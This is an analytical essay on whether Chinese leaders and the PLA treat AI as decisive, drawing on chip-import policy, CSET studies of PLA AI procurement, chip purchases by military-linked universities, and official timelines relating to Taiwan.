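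These estimates don't contradict each other because they measure different things. Lin compared how much computing power each country has, while Liang compared how much a laboratory needs to reach a given result. Liang's figure is probably out of date, since DeepSeek's later models were much more efficient. Neither figure was a careful measurement, and engineers who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage.

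Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, had the opposite incentive, because Huawei is the main domestic supplier of alternatives to American chips. Yet he told the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, in June 2025 that Huawei's individual chips were still a generation behind American ones, but that linking many of them together could make up for it.

Chinese models came close to the American frontier in 2026 despite the chip shortage, so computing power does not directly determine how capable a model is. The shortage still hurts the industry commercially. Trivium China (2026) estimated in April that Chinese AI laboratories earned about one-hundredth as much revenue as their American rivals, and said that the industry did not have enough chips to serve its customers.

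### Why turn down scarce chips

Beijing knew about the shortage and still kept most H200s out. That decision is hard to reconcile with the first reading, at least if that reading includes a belief that AGI is near and decisive. A government with that belief would presumably fill every available data centre with the chips and leave concerns about Huawei's profits for later. This argument is open to several objections.

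One possible explanation is security. A government that thinks AI is decisive might be especially afraid of running it on chips that an enemy could track or switch off. This fear is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the pattern of approvals very well. Beijing let leading companies use H200s to train their best models, where sabotage could do the most damage, and wanted Chinese chips for inference, which is more routine. A university with close PLA ties also bought H200s in October, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). Security probably matters more for government systems than for the companies that make up most of the demand.

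Support for domestic chipmakers explains more. Chinese chipmakers need customers to fund the next generation of chips and to give programmers a reason to write software for them. If every company could buy H200s, few would choose a less mature alternative. This explanation also fits a *Financial Times* report that Chinese officials used trade talks in 2025 to ask Washington to relax its limits on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei and other Chinese firms need to make their own AI chips.

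Whether this policy makes sense depends on how long the competition will last. Suppose China can import 100 units of computing power a year while its own industry keeps producing 20, for a total of 120 a year. If it refuses imports instead, it starts with 20 units a year, but domestic production grows by 50 percent annually because companies have to buy Chinese. After three years, China would have accumulated 360 units with imports and only 95 without them. Refusing imports would not produce the larger total until the eighth year, or somewhat sooner if Washington cut off the supply.

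These numbers are invented, and the real choice is less stark because Beijing allowed some imports. But they illustrate why a government that expected decisive AGI within two or three years would find the policy very hard to justify, while for one that expects a long competition it could be a good investment. Trivium China thinks the policy is wrong even for a long competition. It calls the refusal a "huge mistake" because domestic chipmakers depend on the AI companies that the refusal holds back.

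The supply of American chips was uncertain. Washington had allowed, blocked and again allowed H20 sales within a few years, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s less than a year after Trump approved them. This uncertainty is a good reason not to depend on American chips, but a weaker reason to leave 600,000 of them in Hong Kong, since chips that have already arrived would keep working after another ban.

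It's also possible that Beijing does hold sense (c) and has misjudged its own industry. If officials rely on optimistic reports from Chinese chipmakers, they may think they are giving up very little. The July policy change suggests that by then they knew domestic chips were not good enough for some training. They responded with a limited exception and left the large stockpile on hold.

### Which reading fits best

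The second reading, that Beijing sees the chip controls as one part of a lasting effort to hold China back, explains the most. It fits Xi's description of the pressure on China as all-round, Beijing's bargaining over minerals, tariffs and technology together, and officials' complaints about lost markets as well as lost chips. It also explains why Beijing did not change course when Washington relaxed the controls. If Beijing expected the wider effort to continue, it would have little reason to relax when offered one chip. Xi had already called for self-reliance in chips in April 2025, and Sinocism wrote at the time that the two countries would build separate AI systems "no matter how much the US might pull back".

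Some of the language is messaging, particularly the standard protests against minor measures. But if Beijing used "containment" only as a slogan, it would have let its companies buy the H200s and declared victory. Instead, it accepted higher costs and slower work at some of China's most admired companies.

A weaker form of the first reading is still plausible. When Beijing did approve H200s, it directed them to training at a few leading companies, so it evidently cares about having models near the frontier, not only about wide use. Its spending on domestic chips also fits sense (b). The H200 episode is mainly evidence against sense (c) combined with a short deadline. It is much weaker evidence that Chinese leaders don't believe AGI will be decisive one day, because a leader who expected AGI in fifteen years might also give up some computing power now to have a secure supply later.

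## Whether military spending and purchases match the words

The PLA's purchases are a fairly direct check on whether its leaders hold sense (a), the belief that AI decides who wins battles. If they firmly believe this, they should be funding large, long-running AI programmes and protecting them when commanders change or money is short. If they think AI is useful but unproven, they should be funding many small trials and dropping the ones that fail. If talk of intelligentization is mostly for show, there should be few purchases behind it, or ordinary purchases with "intelligent" in the title.

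The best public evidence comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its researchers collected thousands of documents that the PLA posted online to find suppliers or announce contract winners.

### Who won the contracts

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) studied 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. An award notice names the winner of a contract and usually gives the price. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick out the AI-related notices, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed. Their broad definition of "AI-related" covered drones, virtual reality, data collection and smart manufacturing as well as language models, and excluded only medical systems.

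The prices listed in 2,090 of the notices total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract. The Pentagon estimated China's total military spending in 2024 at between $330 billion and $450 billion. If China spent $330 billion in both years, these contracts accounted for about eight cents of every $100. If the unpriced contracts had the same average value, including them would raise that to 11 cents.

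McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts.

| Type of supplier | Total value of priced contracts | Average priced contract | Contracts with no published price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
| Companies that report no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |

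State-owned companies still win the big contracts. China Electronics Technology Group, whose researcher Wang Li urged China in 2017 to pursue disruptive technologies, won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned company. But companies with no reported state ownership won 764, the most of the three groups. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition company, won the most contracts among them, with 20.

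The PLA's purchases cover a wide range of technologies, and McFaul was struck by that range and by their "sheer ambition," according to CSET. An article for Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* series also describes the PLA as "investing heavily" in AI, but the published sums are not large for a military of this size.

The PLA's AI-related purchases are growing. It published 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent. The value of those awards rose 12.5 percent, while China's announced defence budget grew 7.2 percent in 2024. This suggests that AI is getting a larger share of military spending, but one year's growth from a small base is weak evidence of a change in priorities.

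A small share of spending also doesn't have to mean a low priority. Software costs much less than aircraft carriers, so any military that bought both would spend most of its money on the carriers. In 2021, CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* examined 343 AI equipment contracts from 2020 and concluded that AI was "a small fraction" of the PLA's purchasing. But it also judged that the PLA was investing roughly as much in AI as the US military, whose commanders cared about AI in 2020.

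### What the PLA asked for

Award notices are often vague about the product. Requests for proposals are more useful because the buyer has to tell companies what it wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. It concentrates on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and leaves most requests for robots, vehicles, chips and training to later studies.

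Many of the requests address a specific military problem, often an American strength. The PLA wanted AI to pick out submarines from underwater noise, work out satellites' orbits, and combine images from satellites and drones to track ships. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes.

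Other purchases are much more mundane. One security order included more than 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses. Another buyer wanted to search people's payment records for signs of gambling. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians. Such tools may help the Party keep its army obedient, but they have little to do with winning battles.

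The requests were often for small, short projects, with deadlines of three to six months. It is less clear that most were, because the researchers wrote "most" in the study's summary but "many" in the detailed discussion, and published no count. They found no requests for major weapons systems. They think many of the projects were prototypes or trial purchases, and that the PLA probably had "low expectations for each project's success".

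The detail in these requests counts against the idea that intelligentization is only a slogan. A request written just to please a political superior wouldn't need to specify an acceptable error rate for a camera. But some of the 9,000 requests are probably ordinary computer purchases. Requests for network maintenance seldom mentioned an AI technique, and in some requests about satellites, the researchers couldn't tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or standard orbital mechanics. They counted such cases, so their total is better read as an upper estimate of the AI requests in this set of documents.

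### What open notices leave out

Both collections exclude classified documents, which seriously limits what they can show about the PLA's beliefs. The PLA would be unlikely to advertise for bids on an AI weapon that it expected to decide a war. It posts open notices partly to reach companies that have never worked with it, and a buyer would naturally start a new supplier on a small job. McFaul and colleagues note that companies that do well on public contracts may later get invitation-only work, which outsiders never see. Small public contracts could therefore be the first stage of much larger programmes.

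At least some spending is larger. The Decoder describes a military parade in September 2025 at which the PLA showed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets. Developing a combat aircraft takes far more than $256,000 and six months. But the parade didn't show how much these machines can do by themselves, and most of the money may have gone into engines and airframes rather than AI.

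The documents record what the PLA wanted and whom it hired, but not whether the product worked or any unit adopted it. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests doesn't give a success rate, because the two collections contain different kinds of document and one project can produce several. Outsiders also can't easily check the requests. The originals are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withheld citations to individual documents because the material was sensitive.

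Even with perfect records, small trials would be hard to interpret. Suppose an admiral has 20 proposals for finding submarines with AI, and only one will work, but nobody knows which. Building all 20 at $50 million each would cost $1 billion. Testing each for $250,000 and then building the one that works would cost $55 million, so he should run the tests first even if he is certain that finding submarines will decide the war.

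Small trials are therefore good evidence that the PLA doesn't yet know which AI tools will work, but much weaker evidence of how much it expects from the ones that do. To learn that, researchers would have to follow the successful trials for several years and see whether the PLA bought the products in large numbers and reorganized units to use them.

### A bet on incremental gains

The CSET researchers gave their own interpretation in *China's AI Arsenal*, published in *Foreign Affairs* on 2 March 2026. Lim took the idea that AI might make up for weak officers from this essay. Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure* reports their argument that the PLA is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is betting on incremental gains. On this account, China's advantage comes from trying many cheap things quickly, which the Pentagon's purchasing system is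 too slow to do.

Bresnick writes in CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* that for now AI will "augment, not replace" the way the PLA already plans to fight. That plan is mostly about information. After observing how well American forces could see the battlefield in the 1991 Gulf War, Chinese strategists concluded that the side with better information would have a decisive advantage. The Pentagon's 2024 report to Congress on Chinese military power describes multi-domain precision warfare as the PLA's "core operational concept", which means using AI and large amounts of data to find the weak points in an enemy's forces and strike them.

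In this concept, AI finds the targets, and missiles and aircraft destroy them. A planner who accepted it could think that AI is necessary for victory without thinking that the side with the better AI will win. The requests for data fusion and target tracking fit this view very well. They also fit the early steps of the theory of intelligentized warfare, so we can't tell from them whether the PLA intends to go beyond those steps.

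The incremental interpretation is probably right for 2023 and 2024, but it may already be out of date. All the documents predate DeepSeek's rise in January 2025, the Iran war and the much stronger models of 2026, any of which could have persuaded the PLA to make bigger commitments.

### Borrowed models and a handful of chips

Later reporting suggests that the PLA responded to better AI by adopting existing technology from Chinese companies. DeepSeek appeared in PLA procurement notices increasingly often during 2025, and new military uses appeared regularly, according to a Jamestown Foundation study cited by the Taipei Times (2025). The newspaper linked this to "algorithmic sovereignty", Beijing's term for relying less on Western technology. A US State Department spokesperson accused DeepSeek of "willingly" supporting China's military and intelligence operations. The PLA wouldn't necessarily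 need the company's help, because the models are open.

The PLA was also willing to depart from its usual purchasing practices to get AI models. Many of its requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, but Probasco and colleagues found some from 2023 and 2024 that asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

Using a commercial model is quick and cheap, which suits a buyer looking for incremental gains. It could also make sense for a military that expected a great deal from advanced AI, since the companies have more chips and more of the best engineers. But it makes it less likely that the PLA was secretly so far ahead of the companies that it had no use for their models.

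Military-linked institutions have also sought American chips despite US controls. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs* reported in June 2026 that at least seven universities that support the armed forces and defence industry were seeking Nvidia's H200. Two of them, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the PLA. Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) cites a November CNN report that at least six universities on the US blacklist had bought restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, including two with known military ties that had bought them in the previous few months.

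PLA units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, according to a study by the data company WireScreen described in The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Nearly half of the requests were for two Nvidia chips, the A100 and A800. The records don't show whether the controlled chips ever arrived, so "acquiring" is too strong a word in the title of WireScreen's announcement, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

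Some university purchases are better documented, and they are small. Baptista (2026) found in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* that Northwestern Polytechnical bought two H200s for its management school in October, for about $123,000. In January, its cybersecurity school had signed two seven-month contracts to rent servers with eight H200s each, for adapting existing models and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Another of its institutes rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow, which is useful for designing aircraft and missiles but not for improving chatbots.

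C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. There must be others it didn't find.

The number of chips limits what a buyer can do with them. The large training run that would take 10,000 H200s 17 days would take nearly 60 years on one of Northwestern Polytechnical's rented eight-chip servers. Eight chips are plenty to train an existing model to recognize ships or answer questions about radar manuals, which is probably the kind of work these buyers plan to do.

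These records therefore contain no sign of the military attempt to build the world's most advanced model that sense (c) might lead one to expect. They don't rule out a secret programme, which could get its computing power from a company or a state data centre. But an institution that buys chips two at a time probably doesn't have thousands to spare elsewhere.

### Warheads, carriers and a new force

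China's nuclear build-up shows how its leadership acts when it commits to a weapon. In 2020, the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads. In its December 2025 report, it put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It also judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields, and that the navy wanted nine aircraft carriers by 2035, up from three. The Pentagon uses these reports to justify its budget to Congress, so it has some reason to stress the threat, but commercial satellites have photographed the silos and the ships.

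These programmes are large and long-running, and they have continued through changes of commander. The nuclear build-up went on even after the purge of the Rocket Force's leaders. The open record shows no comparable programme for military AI. The closest candidates are the drones and autonomous aircraft from the 2025 parade, but China has not published what they cost or how many it plans to build.

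The comparison is slightly biased against AI, because satellites can see missile silos but might find no trace of a very good targeting program, which could run on a few servers. Warheads and carriers also do things that AI can't, so a country that believed in sense (a) would still want them. The comparison shows that Xi has not cut back on traditional weapons to pay for AI, but not whether he would if he had to choose.

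Besides spending money, the PLA has reorganized. In April 2024 Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had handled space, cyber and electronic warfare for about eight years, and replaced it with three smaller organizations. One of them, the Information Support Force, builds and protects the networks that connect the rest of the military. Xi attended its founding ceremony and put it directly under the Central Military Commission.

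Breaking up a branch of the armed forces is disruptive, so the reform is a more serious commitment than another speech. It would also help the PLA use AI, since a targeting system is of little use if it can't get data from the navy's radars to the army's missiles. But the new force's main job is informatization, and the PLA would need better networks even if AI stopped improving. The reform fits a leadership that thinks information decides wars and expects AI to help process it.

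### Faster machines under the same command system

If the PLA expected wars fought at machine speed, it would have to change how its officers command and train as well as what it buys. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study of the PLA's readiness, gives reasons to doubt that the PLA has gone very far with these changes. The title is a PLA phrase for the complacency of an army that has not fought for a long time.

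The command structure is the clearest problem. PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, who represents the Party. Jones and colleagues warn that the two could disagree in combat, and that the system could limit rapid response and initiative. An AI system that plans quickly doesn't help much if two officers are then slow to agree on the plan. The Party keeps commissars to protect its control over the army, and has evidently accepted some loss of speed in return. This suggests that its leaders may not believe the faster side always wins.

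The PLA created permanent joint commands during the last decade, and Jones and colleagues expect these to improve cooperation between the services. But they think the PLA still has to change its command habits and culture, and they expect it to have trouble with dynamic targeting, which means finding and hitting targets that nobody planned for in advance. This is one of the tasks where AI should be most useful, and the PLA has asked for a lot of software to help with it. Jones and colleagues' findings suggest that the software has not solved the problem yet.

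Jones and colleagues also call submarine and anti-submarine warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles' heel", and many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read were for AI to detect submarines. The PLA seems to be buying AI to fix known weaknesses, which is sensible whether or not AI transforms war.

The false reporting that threatens the data for planning software also affects training. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates and proficiency reports among the effects of corruption. Officers may also report that failed experiments went well, which could make the small trials less useful than they look.

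The study looks for weaknesses, to balance other work that concentrates on China's progress. Jones and colleagues relied partly on interviews with American, Australian, Indian, Japanese, Philippine and Taiwanese personnel who had encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air or on land. These people can judge how a Chinese ship manoeuvres, but they seldom see how its staff uses software. The study is therefore strong evidence that the old command problems remain, but weaker evidence of how much AI the PLA already uses in its headquarters.

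### How well the purchases fit each prediction

The prediction of many small trials fits the public record best. The PLA buys AI for nearly every kind of military task, usually in small amounts and often on short deadlines, and it uses companies' models instead of waiting for its own. The idea that the talk is only for show fits worst, because thousands of requests and a growing number of contracts take too much effort for that, even though some of the purchases are surely ordinary equipment labelled as AI.

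It is harder to rule out that PLA leaders think AI will be decisive. They have shown far less visible commitment to AI than to nuclear weapons, and they have kept a command system that hinders faster decisions, so they probably did not expect AI to decide a war within the few years these records cover. But leaders who believed AI would be decisive in the long term, and were still working out which systems to buy, could have left much the same public record. Discovering even one large, long-running secret programme would make that explanation considerably more likely.

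## Whether Chinese sources see AI as an opportunity, a threat or a deadline

Someone who thinks that AI decides battles, sense (a), or is a leading source of national power, sense (b), must also judge which country it favors, and that judgment affects when to act. A Chinese planner who expects AI to help China overtake the United States has a reason to wait, because the balance should be better for China in ten years, while one who expects the Americans to pull further ahead may want to act before they do. Chinese authors express both expectations, sometimes in the same article, and rarely give a date for either.

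### A chance to overtake

Optimists argue that a new stage of warfare gives every country a fresh start, since nobody has yet built an intelligentized force. General Liu Guozhi, who wanted the PLA to overtake its rivals during this shift, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity", according to Bresnick. China Policy's *military AI key to future wars* summarizes an expert's similar advice in *Study Times*, a Party newspaper, that China should grasp a strategic opportunity.

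PLA authors call this "leapfrog development", which means skipping steps that the leading country had to take. Kania saw it as a change of strategy. Since the 1990s the PLA had looked for "trump card" weapons to exploit weak points in American networks, an approach suited to a weaker army. By 2017 it also wanted to lead in technologies where the United States had no decisive advantage and might never get one.

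This optimism seems to be the majority view. Bresnick found it among Chinese defence scholars generally, and Iida found that the PLA hoped to gain the upper hand in future wars by preparing for intelligentized warfare. But both relied on texts by people who had chosen to write about military AI, who are probably keener on it than the average officer.

The idea that everyone starts together is the weak point, because military AI needs data, networks and chips, and the United States had a head start in all three. Chai and Hsieh (2024), writing from Taiwan, make this point in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*. They agree that intelligentization has opened a "window of opportunity" for China to narrow the gap, but they don't expect China to reverse its disadvantage in military AI soon, partly because of American technology restrictions. They think the PLA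 could partly compensate by concentrating on a few kinds of combat or by using existing equipment in new ways.

### The fear of falling further behind

The same technology could also increase the American lead. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who warned of a surprise attack with AGI, told officers to study AGI deeply "so as not to fall behind" (full translation in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*). A 2020 PLA Daily article described the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does something risky because it can't trust the other to hold back. Its author expected armies to deploy AI before it was reliable, since no great power would risk falling behind its rival.

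Civilian officials have heard the same worry. A text in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* urges them to avoid a "digital gap" in AI. The usual recommendation is to spend more and work faster. An article on China-US Focus says China and the United States both fear falling behind and therefore put more money into weapons and defences.

Chinese authors seem to describe AI as a threat about as often as an opportunity, though nobody has counted properly. Many of the scholars Bresnick studied expressed both views. The two are consistent, because the PLA would not need to overtake a rival if it weren't behind. Expressing both also helps authors politically, since they can cite the danger to argue that the PLA must spend money on AI and the opportunity to argue that the money won't be wasted.

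Jia and Wang take a third position. They expect AI to help preserve the balance between the great powers, and on this view neither side has much reason to hurry.

### Missiles that AI could find

The most specific Chinese fear is that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on enough missiles surviving an attack to hit back. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports this warning from Chinese researchers, summarizing a *New York Times* review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Two of the researchers, at the Academy of Military Sciences, wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

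A small improvement in detection can greatly reduce a country's ability to retaliate. Suppose China has 100 mobile launchers and the United States can find and destroy 80, leaving 20 to retaliate. If better AI raises the number destroyed to 98, only two are left. At that rate, China would need 1,000 launchers for 20 to survive. These numbers are invented, but they show why a country with a fairly small arsenal might worry more about AI than one with a large arsenal.

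Chinese experts disagree about how much drone swarms threaten China's nuclear deterrent. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a 2021 op-ed in *PLA Daily* described a scenario in which swarms get through air defences and destroy China's ability to retaliate, which it called "unilaterally assured destruction". Skeptics say drones with ordinary explosives can't do much damage to a reinforced silo. They also doubt that drones could find launchers hidden in mountain caves, or that any navy could deploy enough underwater drones to search the oceans for submarines.

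This fear could create pressure to act early, because a country that expects to lose its deterrent might prefer a confrontation while it still has one. But the experts in the Jamestown Foundation's survey recommend defensive remedies, such as backup networks and more mobile missiles that can get past defences. China is also testing AI to help its missiles evade defences, according to Stanciuc. These remedies take years and would make waiting safer.

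### The official dates

China's leaders have set dates for modernizing the armed forces and for developing AI, but mostly in separate documents.

| Date | Goal | Connection with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | The PLA's "centenary goal", for the 100th anniversary of its founding | Intelligentization is part of one of four official themes |
| 2027 | 70 percent adoption under AI Plus | Entirely about AI, in the economy and government |
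| 2030 | To be the world's primary AI innovation centre; 90 percent adoption under AI Plus | Entirely about AI, mostly civilian |
| 2035 | To basically complete the modernization of defence and the armed forces | Intelligentization is part of modernization, with no separate target |
| Mid-century | A "world-class" military | No published standard for AI |

The military dates largely follow anniversaries. The PLA turns 100 on 1 August 2027, and the People's Republic in 2049. The Party added the 2027 goal in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT. *China's Taiwan Tryst and The 2027 Question* (Saxena, 2026) cites a bureaucratic explanation from Shen Ming-shih, a Taiwanese defence scholar, that the Party needed a new target because its 2020 deadline for completing mechanization was about to expire.

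In November 2020, a reporter asked Ren Guoqiang, a spokesperson for China's defence ministry, what the 2027 goal meant. Ren gave four themes:

- developing mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together, and faster
- modernizing theory, organization, personnel and equipment
- improving combat training
- strengthening the ability to defend China's sovereignty, security and development interests

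So AI is officially part of the 2027 goal, but Ren did not say how much of it the PLA must have by then. According to Xinhua's July 2026 readout, Xi called for the PLA to meet its 2027 goals but to build an intelligentized system only "gradually". Shen thought that progress on intelligentization would depend on access to chips and "may well fall short of the target". A shortfall would be hard to verify because nobody has published a standard for judging whether the PLA has met the target.

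The later dates are even vaguer. The Hudson Institute notes that in 2017 Xi wanted a world-class military by mid-century, but in 2022 he said China would get there faster and gave no definite deadline.

### How 2027 became a date for Taiwan

Taiwan governs itself, but Beijing considers it part of China and has never ruled out taking it by force. The link between Taiwan and 2027 comes mainly from American officials. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded US forces in the region, told the Senate that the threat to Taiwan could materialize within six years. Axios' *Taiwan 2027* (2025) notes that people now call this period the "Davidson window". Saxena points out that Davidson was also asking for a larger budget at the time.

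General Mark Milley later told Congress that Davidson's assessment apparently rested on a speech in which Xi had moved the deadline for being able to seize Taiwan forward, from 2035 to 2027. Nobody has released the text of the speech. In 2023 the CIA's director, William Burns, said that Xi had told the PLA to be ready by 2027 to invade successfully, but that this didn't mean he had decided to invade.

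China has never publicly confirmed such an order, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). The American officials in that report think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, because purges have delayed military preparations and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. If the governing party wins again, one of them expects 2028 to become "pretty sporty". They also think China has learned from the wars in Iran and Ukraine that an invasion would have to be quick. None of the reasons they give for when China might act concerns progress in AI.

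### Windows that last for minutes

Some Chinese phrases sound like deadlines in English. PLA authors want to "seize the initiative", grasp a "strategic opportunity" and use a "window" before it closes.

"Initiative" usually means being able to make the enemy react to you. PLA Daily (2021) used the word in an article on intelligentized war, which included a heading about a fleeting "window of advantage". The article measured this window by the time an army takes to complete the OODA loop. It gave about three days for the Gulf War of 1991, three hours for Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes for Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes for Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones found and struck targets almost at once. The figures look too neat to be careful measurements, but they show that the window is the short time in which a commander can hit a target during a battle.

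Officials and scholars also use these phrases for much less dramatic subjects. *Change and Development of Military Research Paradigm in the Age of Intelligence* calls for China to "seize the first chance" in reforming how military researchers work. According to Kania, Xi has said that "only the innovators win" in military competition, a general principle that isn't tied to any particular period.

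In 2002 Jiang Zemin, then the Party's leader, called the first two decades of the century a period of "strategic opportunity". He meant that China should use a fairly calm world to develop its economy, an opportunity that a war would have ended.

Even explicit warnings that time is running out are not very informative. The South China Morning Post's *Shake off old ideas, general warns PLA* reports an earlier warning from a PLA general about cyberwarfare and smaller, faster units. He said that China had already missed the revolutions in firearms and mechanization, and that overcautious leaders could miss their "last historic opportunity". PLA authors have since described AI as another such opportunity.

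### AI and the timing of action over Taiwan

The main official texts do not link expected progress in AI to when China might act over Taiwan. These texts are the 2017 AI plan, the 2019 white paper, the congress reports of 2017 and 2022, and the readouts on AI and military modernization. Rong and Hu discuss striking first with AGI, but they mention neither Taiwan nor a date. No other authoritative Chinese source is known to make the link. PLA newspapers and journals print thousands of articles a year, though, so a less prominent author may have made it without attracting attention abroad.

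Ren's explanation of the 2027 goal comes closest. He listed intelligentization among the things the PLA should improve, alongside its ability to defend "sovereignty", which in Chinese official language includes the claim to Taiwan. He didn't say that AI would make an attack possible, or that American progress would make one urgent.

Chinese discussion of Taiwan's future often focuses on politics. According to a 2023 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, the prominent Chinese scholars Yan Xuetong and Wang Jisi both said Beijing remained very patient about peaceful unification. Neither scholar is an official, and the essay appeared before the AI advances of the past three years.

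The military obstacles also have little to do with AI. PLA authors plan for a blockade, missile and air strikes, and a landing. Saxena argues that the PLA could probably get troops ashore now, but would struggle to supply them without capturing a port. China has built barges that link up into a temporary pier. Three of them would need 40 to 60 minutes to unload a battalion of about 150 vehicles, and they would be easy targets throughout. AI could help the PLA find the missile launchers that threaten the barges, but the PLA would still need a pier even with better models.

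### What outside analysts infer

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, by the American researchers Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), makes the most detailed argument for a link between AI competition and an attack on Taiwan. Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC makes nearly all of the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's. People used to call this a "silicon shield" because an attack would cut off chips that China needed too. American export controls have weakened the shield by denying China many of those chips. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead, they could attack Taiwan to stop the flow of chips.

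This argument implies something like a deadline, because an attack would slow American AI most if it came before the United States became meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can reach that point before 2030.

The argument relies on sense (c), a lasting lead for whoever is first, and on a belief that the lead is close. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick take their sense of urgency mainly from American politicians and Silicon Valley executives. Their Chinese evidence is complaints from Huawei and DeepSeek about a shortage of computing power, and Xi's reported 2027 order. They cite no Chinese text that proposes attacking Taiwan to slow American AI, although Bresnick had earlier surveyed Chinese writing on military AI. They also say that politics will remain the main influence on Beijing's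 decision and that Chinese leaders may think the talk of AGI is overblown.

Beijing has since kept most of Nvidia's H200 chips out of the mainland, which weakens the argument. Those chips would have helped Chinese laboratories keep up at far less risk than a war, though they would not have stopped American progress.

Defense One (2025), reporting on a hearing in Washington, suggested that taking Taiwan might give China's leaders an enduring advantage. Moore, in *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard*, finds that 11 of 13 strategic, political and military indicators favor action soon. He judges that Xi has a "closing window of opportunity", but Xi has not said this himself.

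CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) is more cautious, finding that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not yet the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley. It also argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail to. Even so, it expects the race to increase the risk of conflict. It also recommends that Washington run an exercise on when it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Chinese planners who read that could reasonably worry more about when the United States might act than about any deadline of their own.

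A war over Taiwan could also start for reasons unrelated to AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says there is a decent chance of a conflict before either government takes AGI very seriously. In that case, the attack alone would not show that AI had influenced its timing.

### Why silence proves little

Public Chinese sources are unlikely to connect AI with Taiwan, even if Chinese leaders do. A government planning a war keeps the date secret, and a PLA officer who published it would face serious punishment. Bresnick also warns that Chinese authors may censor themselves and that the state may remove whole publications.

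Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they do, and a 10 percent chance that such a connection would have appeared in public if it existed. Finding nothing should lower the first estimate only to about 18 percent. If the chance of it appearing in public were 60 percent, finding nothing would lower the estimate to about 9 percent. For a secret war plan, the first case is much more realistic. Finding nothing is slightly better evidence that the idea is not a standard theme in PLA teaching, because an army has to explain its standard themes to many officers.

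Real preparations would be harder to hide. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) argued that there should be reliable signs if Beijing were planning a war. But mobilization would show only that a war was close, not that AI was a reason for it. Evidence of that would have to involve AI itself, such as a sudden rush to stockpile advanced chips just before mobilization, or repeated exercises in disabling Taiwan's chip factories. A mobilization soon after an American AI breakthrough would suggest a link, but Taiwan's politics could happen to produce the same timing.

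The strongest documentary evidence that Chinese leaders see AI as a deadline would be a published speech or Party document in which Xi said that American progress in AI was reducing the time left for unification. A restricted PLA textbook that taught officers the same thing would be nearly as strong.

Chinese leaders could also see AI as a reason to wait before acting on Taiwan. If the Party congress in late 2027 set a date in the 2030s for completing an intelligentized military, and told the PLA to be ready for a conflict over Taiwan only after that date, that would be strong evidence that they expect AI to improve their chances over time.
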